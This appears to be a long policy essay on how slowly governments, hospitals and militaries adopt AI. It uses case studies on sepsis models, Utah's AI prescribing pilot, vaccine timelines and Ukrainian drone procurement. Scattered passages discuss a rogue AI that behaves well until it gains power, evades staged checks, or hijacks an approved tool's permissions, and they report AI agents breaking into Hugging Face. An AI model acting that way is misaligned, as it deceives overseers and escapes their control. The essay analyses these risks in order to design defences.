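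Her explanations of the delay are more convincing than her measurements. Agencies keep sensitive data under many different policies, and some of it is still on paper. They also have old computer systems and too few technical staff. Employees who try something new risk blame if it fails and gain little if it works. Few of these problems go away when a better model comes out, so she expects the delay to persist.

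She also expects the gap to widen, for two reasons. First, organisations that use AI well earn money and experience that help them adopt the next system, so an agency's delay could grow relative to theirs. Second, even a constant delay produces a growing gap if progress is faster than linear. This is true of the absolute gap, but in the earlier formula a constant delay leaves tools weaker by a constant factor, which grows only if capability starts to double faster. For an agency 18 months behind, that factor would rise from about 23 to about 500 if the doubling time fell from four months to two.

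Vaintrob worries that slow adoption could end in a rush. After a conspicuous failure, or when a new administration makes AI a priority, agencies might adopt it all at once, with little time to test it or build their own tools. By then there might be fewer suppliers, so the government would have less bargaining power. The systems would also be more capable and more likely to act on their own, so a bad one would do more harm. *AI 2027* describes such a rush in the armed forces.

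She concedes that early adoption could also backfire. Officials who get used to harmless AI may lose their caution, and people who control the systems could steer agencies in ways that are hard to notice. She therefore favors measures that serve both speed and caution, rather than arguing for either in general. Examples include hiring technical staff, cleaning up data, and letting one agency reuse another's approval. Safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they need them most.

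### What the reviews protect against

Agencies that skip reviews to save time expose themselves to hackers as well as faulty software. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that, according to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

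The AI tool used in the theft was one of Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new thing about the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

The thieves were people, but a rogue AI could do the same thing. An attacker who takes over an approved tool also gets its permissions, without winning anybody's trust. A good review of an agent that can open a dam's gates would therefore cover what the agent can reach, whose instructions it follows, which actions need a second person's approval, and how quickly staff can switch it off. The same questions apply to an agent that only reads the dam's records, but mistakes in that review would do much less harm.

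A $400,000 review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $6.3 billion loss by about one in 16,000. Expense is a poor reason for an agency to skip a review, and the main drawback is the time the agency spends without the new tool. A review might have revealed that an AI tool had too much access, but it wouldn't have stopped an employee from going to a sham interview.

If reviewers spend a year reading descriptions of security measures, the product will have changed by the time they finish, and the agency will have waited without gaining much protection. FedRAMP's automated checks could in principle be both faster and safer, because they keep running after approval. FedRAMP has also become stricter in some ways. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, FedRAMP's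 director, Pete Waterman, said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't be allowed to sell to the government. Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to fix such flaws within days. If the rule drives them away, agencies will have fewer products to choose from, but those products will be easier to defend.

Agencies could also save time by matching the review to what the tool can do, as Vaintrob recommends. The dam agency might let an agent read copies of its network records after a week of checks, but take several months before allowing it to shut anything down. The agency would get most of the help with detection early, and the people deciding on the riskier permissions would have months of experience with the agent.

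### Help from outside in an emergency

Government might be able to stay slow in ordinary times and get outside help when it needs it, because AI companies and research groups already have strong tools and people who know how to use them. To prepare for this, Vaintrob proposes standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice under existing law, along with ready-made tools and instructions for installing them quickly. In case the government remains incapable, she also suggests building private or foreign substitutes for some of its functions, such as independent auditors of AI systems.

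But the government still has to adopt a tool that outsiders build. If a research group gave the dam agency a finished agent for free, the agency would still have to authorise it, connect it to old control systems, and decide who acts on its warnings. In an emergency, officials would waive some of these steps. They would then be giving an outsider's software control of a dam just when a rogue AI would have the most to gain from supplying such software.

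Hugging Face managed to set up an unfamiliar model while responding to a break-in, but the model only had to read records. Outside help is most useful for work like that, which needs little access. A borrowed team could also search for flaws in public software or advise officials without access to a government network.

For anything that needs more access, the agency would have to do most of the work beforehand. It could authorise a standby agent, test it on a copy of the dam's control system, and have staff rehearse with it twice a year. The outside group would then only have to supply newer models. Under the old rules, approving each one could have taken up to a year.

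## Medicine, in ordinary times and in an emergency

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so in medicine it is easier to tell whether testing an AI tool was worth the delay. A government reviewer who holds up a tool for a year rarely finds out whether the delay prevented anything. The medical cases below involve no rogue AI, but they are relevant because a hospital, like the water agency, has to decide how far to trust a machine, and because doctors would have to respond if a rogue AI released a disease.

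### Why adoption is slowest where mistakes are costly

The best-known argument for expecting slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades.

Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, people and firms decide whether to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change before the technology has much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory takes time to change the world. For example, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

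Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Developers can't easily foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work, and they can't rush real-world practice when errors injure people. The program AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each round of practice safe before expanding it.

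### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted before testing it

The essay's main medical example is about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They did not count a warning as a success if it came after a doctor had already acted. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of the stays with an alarm, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The most useful alarms were the 183 for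 patients whom doctors had not treated in time.

The researchers also found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study and argued for a higher alarm threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients.

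Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it fits that argument poorly. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model within about three years of its release, so worries about safety can't have slowed adoption much. The model wasn't especially complex either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of logistic regression, a long-established statistical method.

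Hospitals have been much slower to replace the model than they were to install it. Epic released a better version in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, while 95 were using the new one. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems, setting each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

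| Measure | Original model | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version still produces 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Its performance varied so much between sites that Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test it locally.

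A local test need not take long. The Michigan hospitals saw about eight cases of sepsis a day. If they had run the original model for a month without acting on its scores, they would have collected about 240 cases, enough to estimate the share of cases the model missed to within about six percentage points. A smaller hospital would need longer, or could pool its results with other hospitals.

A month of silent testing is worth delaying adoption for, because it produces evidence that could change the decision. Waiting a year for a committee to meet produces no such evidence, and neither does keeping the original model for years after it has failed a test and a better one has become available.

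### Whether slow adoption also holds back a rogue AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the barriers to AI's benefits also limit its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Organisations don't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. In one of their examples, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of a factory. In September 2025 they added, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, even a brilliant AI chemist would need somebody to give it a laboratory.

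This argument is persuasive for a clumsy AI that has to prove itself reliable before people give it more responsibility. An AI that behaves well until it has enough power is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception an important engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help people detect it. They also point out that defenders can examine a model's internals, which they can't do with a human intruder.

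Their argument doesn't cover an AI that gains access by breaking in rather than by being promoted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that a human attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A rogue AI doesn't need to either, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face.

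Narayanan and Kapoor would counter attackers through resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. Their examples include better email filters, AI that finds software flaws, and checks on orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon. But institutions have to adopt these defences too, and the same barriers slow that adoption. A hospital that keeps a discredited sepsis model for years may be just as slow to replace a weak network monitor. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, an attacker who doesn't face those barriers has a large advantage.

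The May essay accepts part of this, blaming "sclerosis in the federal government" for some of the failure to invest in resilience. It warns that policymakers who don't invest may be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

### Doctors who didn't wait for their hospitals

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the fullest reply to the original essay, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis model faces much the same steps as the water agency, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what she has missed. Scott Alexander, a doctor and co-author of *AI 2027*, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly.

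According to the reply, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, while AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The figure for doctors is much weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to come from a 2024 poll described in the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). The poll was open only to doctors who already used general-purpose chatbots, and just over 100 answered. It suggests that about three-quarters of such doctors consulted chatbots on clinical decisions, but it can't show how many doctors used chatbots at all. Of the respondents, 97% said they checked the answers in some way.

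They had reason to. In an example from the same article, the chief medical officer of a health information company asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a urinary infection and deliberately left out that the patient was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. Doctors get far more from a chatbot when they know which details to mention.

A larger survey gives some support to both sides. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 doctors in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI at work, more than double the share in 2023.

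| Use of AI | Share of doctors, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 28% |
| Translation | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% |

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cited earlier figures from the association that put the share using AI for help with diagnosis at 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Use for diagnosis has therefore grown by only about six percentage points in three years, while general use has spread very quickly. The categories overlap in practice, though, because a doctor who asks for a summary of the current treatment for pneumonia may well act on it soon afterwards.

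The guide's broader answer to the AI Futures Project is that "deployment is not diffusion", which is close to economists' distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Better models also don't automatically improve care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the leading models outscore most doctors on structured tests of clinical reasoning but have not consistently improved results in practice. Nearly half of the studies still use simulated cases instead of real patients' data.

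The two groups are partly describing different risks. If a rogue AI needs one careless person to give it a password, the boldest users matter most, and the AI Futures Project is right to watch them. But a hospital's ability to keep treating patients during an attack depends more on its slowest department. Both accounts can be true of the same hospital, and its staff would then be exposed to AI well before the hospital could use AI to defend itself.

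In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that industries would hand over tasks fairly gradually until someone built "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually every human task as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if this happened within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They had already written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI could repeatedly improve itself.

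Both groups also agreed that the AI systems of the time should not have autonomous control over critical systems. A water agency that followed this advice could use an agent to monitor its pumps, but a person would have to make the important decisions, even at night.

### Utah's way of earning trust

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gives an AI from Nolla Health more freedom as evidence about it builds up. The AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions in Utah for nearly 200 common medicines.

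| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

How much trust is justified at each stage depends on how many patients the doctors have reviewed. If they find no serious error among 100 patients, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. If they find none among 500, that limit falls to 0.6%, and getting it below 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients without a serious error. An error rate of 0.6% would be alarming for chemotherapy, but it may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes would do little lasting harm. The short list of treatments probably protects patients as much as the reviews do.

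The AI advances through the stages based on the number of patients, not the time elapsed. At 20 patients a day, it would reach the last stage in 25 days, after 500 patients. The water agency could copy this for common, reversible actions, such as blocking a suspicious login, and an engineer might be able to check the first 500 actions within weeks. The agency would have much more trouble with rare decisions, such as shutting down a treatment plant during an attack. It would need drills for these because real attacks are too infrequent to provide 500 cases.

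Staged checks are better at finding incompetence than bad intentions. A rogue AI could prescribe carefully for 500 patients and then change its behaviour. Random checks make this riskier for the AI if it can't tell which decisions a doctor will check. If doctors checked one prescription in 20 and the AI wrote 20 harmful ones, the doctors would see at least one harmful prescription about 64% of the time. But they would miss a single harmful act 19 times out of 20, so an AI that could do great damage in one step needs firm limits on what it can do, however good its record.

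The record also describes one particular model, so if the company replaced that model after the 500th patient, the earlier results would be weaker evidence about the new one. Repeating the first stage for every update would require 100 more approvals from the doctor each time, a small burden compared with the year that a federal agency could once have spent waiting for permission to change a product.

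### How long a Covid-19 vaccine took

In an epidemic, people die while researchers collect evidence, so the pressure to shorten every step is strong. The Covid-19 vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health shows which steps could be shortened. It uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow these instructions to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise.

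| Date | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | 0 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | 2 | Moderna and the institutes settle the vaccine's design |
| 7 February | 27 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials |
| 16 March | 65 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 29 May | 139 | A second, larger trial begins |
| 27 July | 198 | The final trial begins, with about 30,000 people |
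| 30 November | 324 | Moderna reports 94% efficacy and applies for authorisation |
| 18 December | 342 | The US Food and Drug Administration authorises emergency use |
| 25 May 2021 | 500 | Half of American adults are fully vaccinated, with this vaccine or another |

Design took two of the 342 days before authorisation, or about 0.6%. By the earlier formula for partial speed-ups, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made the whole process only 1.006 times faster.

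The two days do not include years of earlier research. Scientists had already learned from related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape, and Moderna had spent a decade learning to make mRNA. Better AI could have shortened that research a good deal. It could also matter much more for a virus from an unfamiliar family, because nobody could settle on a vaccine design for one in two days.

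#### What ran in parallel

Much of the time saved came from starting steps before earlier ones had finished. Researchers tested the vaccine in animals while the first volunteers were receiving it. Moderna prepared its larger trials while the small ones were still running. In August 2020, months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses so that factories could produce them during the final trial, even though they would be worthless if the trial failed.

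The government risked money to save time without giving up the evidence from the trial. An agency could do something similar with AI by paying engineers to connect a new tool to copies of its records while reviewers were still examining the tool, and writing off the cost if they rejected it.

#### What faster thinking could not have shortened

The final trial took 126 days from its first dose to the main result. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so nobody could contribute to the main result for the first six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid-19 in their ordinary lives. By the end of November, 196 had done so, and 185 of them had received a placebo. The Food and Drug Administration also wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose,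 because some side effects take weeks to appear, and AI cannot shorten that wait.

The 133 days between the first volunteer and the final trial were easier to shorten, but they helped Moderna choose a dose. Severe side effects were more common at the highest of the three doses in the first trial, and Moderna used the middle one in the final trial.

AI might have helped to plan the trials, find places where infections were about to rise, and review the application. If it had removed the two days of design, the 18 days between the application and the authorisation, and half of those 133 days, the vaccine would have arrived after about 256 days instead of 342, or 1.3 times faster. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers could have shown researchers sooner whether the vaccine worked, but more capable AI would not have settled what risks people should be allowed to take.

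After authorisation, it took another 158 days to vaccinate half of American adults. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. Those delays came from manufacturing, contracts, export rules, cold storage and people who didn't want the injection.

### The 100 Days Mission

In June 2021, G7 leaders backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the world recognising a pandemic threat. On 20 April 2020, 100 days after the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence was published, Moderna's first small vaccine trial was still under way.

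The mission depends on doing much of the work before an outbreak, because a 126-day trial doesn't fit into 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, supports work on prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. When a new virus appeared, developers would adapt a prototype that had already been through safety trials. Regulators could then allow limited emergency use based on the prototype's record and early signs of an immune response, while a larger trial continued. The first people vaccinated this way would take a bigger risk than the first members of the public who received Moderna's vaccine.

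Two outbreaks have tested parts of the plan. Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September 2024 and began giving health workers an experimental vaccine nine days later. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025 and started a vaccine trial four days later. Both responses were very fast, but each vaccine already existed and doses were in storage. Neither outbreak tested whether the world could design a new vaccine, prove that it worked and produce it for billions of people.

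The mission has also suffered a setback. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Cuts like this do the most harm to the early research that would make it possible to design a vaccine in two days next time.

A disease designed by a rogue AI would be a harder test than either outbreak, because the AI could choose a virus unlike any of the prototypes, or one that spread unnoticed for weeks before the 100 days began. Speed alone would not be enough, because an outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slows it. People would also need protection that works before anyone has identified the virus, such as the air filters and germ-killing lamps that Buterin proposed, and these would need to be in buildings before the outbreak.

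## Drone warfare in Ukraine and the pace of military procurement

In Ukraine, each army studies the other's drones and looks for ways to stop them, so a tool that arrives late may no longer work. Nobody was trying to defeat the sepsis models or the vaccines. A rogue AI might study people's defences and look for ways to defeat them, as the armies do. The war doesn't involve a rogue AI, but it gives some idea of how fast institutions can adapt when their opponent is adapting too.

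### How long an advantage lasts

When Russia or Ukraine introduces a new drone, the other finds a way to jam its radio link to the pilot, and the drone has to be redesigned. In 2023, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. One response was to control drones through a cable. The Australian Lowy Institute writes that these drones are impossible to jam and harder to detect, so jamming has lost much of its effect.

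Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. It describes Russia as mostly reacting, but according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), Russia was the first to use cable-guided drones. The estimate seems to cover fairly large changes in how an army fights, and smaller adjustments can be much quicker.

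Suppose a new drone works well for four months before the other side develops a countermeasure. A unit that gets the drone after eight days can use it for 93% of that time. A unit that waits a month and a half can use it for about 63%, and one that waits six months gets it too late to benefit. In practice the advantage fades gradually, because the other side can't install its countermeasure everywhere at once.

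### How Ukrainian units came to choose their own drones

Ukrainian commanders used to wait months for supplies, according to Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї*. Two linked online systems shortened the wait for many of them in 2025. Brave1 Market, run by the government's defence technology organisation, is a catalogue where units choose products and deal directly with makers. DOT-Chain Defence, which belongs to the Defence Ministry's purchasing agency, handles the contracts and payment, and the state pays.

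Since August 2025, units have also earned points for hitting enemy targets and exchanged the points for equipment. Each hit needs video proof, and officials change the values to steer units towards the targets that matter most. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a drone commander said that destroying a tank was by then worth only eight points, while killing a drone pilot was worth 25.

Makers also get quicker feedback because they can use an online dashboard to track how their products perform in battle, according to ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026). Since August 2026, units have been able to request drones built to their own specifications. Makers can collect up to 70% of the price in advance for goods bought with points, which helps them expand production, according to Ukrinform's *Electronic points can now be exchanged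 for drone parts and technology*.

Approval is also simpler. Units can use their own funds to buy products that the military has not yet formally approved, according to Brave1. This lets the people who will fly an untested drone decide whether to take the risk.

| Date | System | Scale | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | DOT-Chain Defence | 12 brigades, 138 models, 15 makers | Under two weeks |
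| January 2026 | Brave1 Market, orders with points | 240,000 drones ordered, over 160,000 delivered | 10 days on average |
| November 2026 | DOT-Chain Defence | Over 1.5 million drones and other items delivered, from 300 makers | 8 days from stock, a month and a half for advance orders |

The summer figures come from Janes, the January figures from ArmyInform, and the latest from h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). By October, more than 500 combat units were ordering through DOT-Chain Defence, according to Mukhina's *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (2026).

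The 10-day average probably leaves out a lot of waiting. Units ordered 240,000 drones in about six months, or roughly 1,300 a day. At that rate, a 10-day delivery time would leave about 13,000 drones outstanding, but nearly 80,000 were still undelivered, about two months' worth of orders. Orders may have surged just before the count, or the average may mostly reflect products that makers had in stock. The November figures support the second explanation, since advance orders take more than five times as long as goods from stock.

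The marketplace also supplies only one in five of the drones the purchasing agency buys, so its delivery times don't describe Ukrainian procurement as a whole.

#### What can go wrong

When hundreds of units can buy for themselves, more people are in a position to take bribes. In August 2025, Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies accused a member of parliament, local officials and National Guard members of inflating the prices of drones and jamming equipment in return for kickbacks. The newer system for custom orders has some protection. InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026) explains that units can't see who is bidding, that the lowest price wins if the bids are technically identical, and that units must give a reason for backing out. A corrupt officer could still write a specification that only one company can meet.

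Unapproved products are likely to vary in quality because nobody has checked them against a common standard. Small orders limit the damage, since a unit that gets a bad batch can switch to another maker the following week. A ministry that chose the wrong design for the whole army might take far longer to correct the mistake. This reasoning applies to cheap equipment that does little harm when it fails, and it is much less reassuring for an AI agent that can stop a city's pumps.

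Points can also distort what units do, because a filmed drone hit is easier to reward than a week of careful observation. Ukrainian officials seem to have noticed this problem. They have since added points for reconnaissance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

### The American budget cycle

In peacetime, the US Defense Department usually needs more than two years to secure money for a new idea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, budget work typically begins that long before the year in which the department spends the money. Officials first set priorities for the armed forces. Each service then draws up a five-year spending plan, and the department turns the plan's first year into a detailed request to Congress. At three to six months a round, an opponent could adapt four to eight times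 in two years.

Congress also often passes the Defense Department's budget late. The department has spent nearly five years in total under stopgap funding laws since 2011, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). The Commission on PPBE Reform, which reviewed the department's budget process for Congress, recommended replacing it.

Large weapons take far longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now need more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. This average covers some of the department's most expensive projects, such as submarines and aircraft, so it is a poor guide to how long small drones take. But GAO also found problems with a faster route that is meant to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, which then took more time to develop.

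### What Replicator delivered

The US Defense Department also tried to speed up procurement in peacetime. On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then its second-in-command, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, each cheap enough for the military to risk losing. It was meant to help deter China, which has more ships, missiles and troops than the United States.

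| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks announces Replicator |
| December 2023 | She approves the first group of systems |
| March 2024 | Congress passes the 2024 budget, six months late |
| May 2024 | Troops receive the first systems |
| About June 2025 | Troops have hundreds of systems, and thousands more are on contract |
| August 2025 | The deadline passes |

Hicks and Sherman, who both worked on Replicator, explain that confirming military needs and choosing products to meet them normally takes one to two years, because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's staff did it in about three months, mainly by running the steps in parallel, much as Moderna did with its vaccine trials. Officials settled matters together on a call when they would usually have passed a memo from office to office.

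Replicator still appears to have missed its target. At the deadline, current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds of systems. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives the same figure, citing a former official. In Aviation Today (2025), former Replicator director T.S. Allen confirmed that hundreds had arrived before he left and called this "sort of, mission accomplished", because thousands more were on order. Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left in January 2025 and that they don't know whether it met its goal in time. Outsiders can't check, because the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is entirely classified.

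Money was one obstacle for Replicator, which was to cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks's team had to take much of the early funding from accounts Congress had approved for other things, and Congress then passed no regular defence budget for 2025. Hicks and Sherman have an interest in blaming Congress, but a witness told the House in October 2023 that the purchasing system couldn't meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. Production was another obstacle, since Allen said drones were still coming off the assembly line when he left.

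Ukrainian units ordered about $1 billion of equipment through Brave1 Market in its first year, according to Delo.ua, and received some 500,000 items, at around $2,000 each. If Replicator's $1 billion had bought 4,000 systems, each would have cost $250,000. The purchases were very different, because equipment for the Pacific has to travel much further and Replicator included vessels and software. Even so, buying quickly is much easier when each item costs $2,000 and a mistaken purchase hardly matters.

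### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Trump administration ordered an overhaul of defence purchasing and started the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones through a series of competitions. Military operators fly the competing drones, officials publish a ranking, and the top-ranked makers get orders. In written testimony to the Senate, West (2026), who heads the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that winning companies would work with front-line test units and improve their products in weekly or monthly cycles.

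| | Original plan | Result or current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drones ordered after the first competition | 30,000 | 22,320 |
| Delivery | All by July 2026 | 13,440, or 60%, by 25 August |
| Makers that had finished | 12 | 3 of 11 |
| Total for the programme | About 340,000 | More than 200,000 |

The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the plan, and Roblin's (2026) *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reports the results. The number of orders is uncertain. In June, the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, put it at 30,000, but Breaking Defense (2026) found only 20,000 on the programme's website.

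Roblin thinks the delay came mostly from a shortage of parts. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components, which American law forbids the US military to use. Officials knew there weren't enough other suppliers and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build factories. The programme removed much of the delay in purchasing, but manufacturing then became the bottleneck. Ukraine avoids this bottleneck by relying on China, which could cut off its supply.

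The drones seem to have improved quickly. In the first competition, early in 2026, only 24% of drones completed the long-distance flight. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models that officials tested at long range completed an even longer one (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Part of the gain may come from a change in competitors. Still, the pace isn't much slower than Defense.info's estimate for a round in Ukraine, though no enemy was trying to stop these drones.

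The programme also delivered far more in under six months than Replicator seems to have delivered in almost two years, but its drones were much cheaper and simpler. There is almost no evidence yet on the wider overhaul. GAO's 12-year average mostly reflects programmes that began long before 2025, so it would hardly have changed even if the reforms were working well.

### How much of the speed came from AI

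Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes Ukrainian networks in which AI helps combine information from sensors, drones and commanders. This can shorten the time between seeing a target and acting on it. AI may also help units and manufacturers learn which drones work.

The faster deliveries can be explained by an online catalogue, direct contracts, points, advance payments and permission to buy unapproved products, all of which would have been possible ten years ago. According to Digital State's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, the first brigade to exchange its points received its drones six days after ordering because it could choose from products that makers were ready to ship and the state would pay for. The United States has the leading AI companies, yet its Replicator programme still had to wait for Congress, and its Drone Dominance programme had to wait for motors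 and batteries.

This is encouraging for institutions that are slow to adopt AI, because they can shorten part of the delay without using AI. Suppose purchasing takes six of the water agency's 18 months. If a national catalogue of defensive tools let the agency order one in ten days, its delay would fall to a little over 12 months. With capability doubling every four months, the best tools would then be about 8 times as capable as the agency's, instead of 23 times. The agency would still have to authorise the tool and connect it to its pumps, and it should be more cautious about following Ukraine's example in those steps.

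Drone makers also need factories, whereas an AI supplier can send a new model to every customer in an afternoon. Defenders could therefore be much faster than either army, but so could a rogue AI. If it needed a week instead of several months to find a way around a new defence, an eight-day delivery would arrive too late. Both armies in Ukraine have to train people, persuade commanders and move goods by lorry, so neither has faced an opponent without such delays.

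### Visible danger and hidden danger

In Ukraine, the money and relaxed rules came because everyone could see the danger. Officials who might normally have insisted on another year of tests knew that soldiers would die while they waited. Users could also tell within days whether a drone worked.

American experience also suggests that visible danger speeds up purchasing. When roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made heavily armoured vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and it bought tens of thousands. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops in these vehicles were about 75% lower than in their previous vehicles. A former manager of the programme credited steady support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget, and doubted most programmes could ever have both.

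A more recent example comes from the Middle East, where American troops face drone attacks. In 2026 the Pentagon delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its forces there, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The figure comes from a Pentagon press release that doesn't explain what counts as a system. The deliveries also followed the reforms of 2025, so the danger to troops doesn't fully explain them. Still, they contrast sharply with Replicator, which prepared for a war that might never happen.

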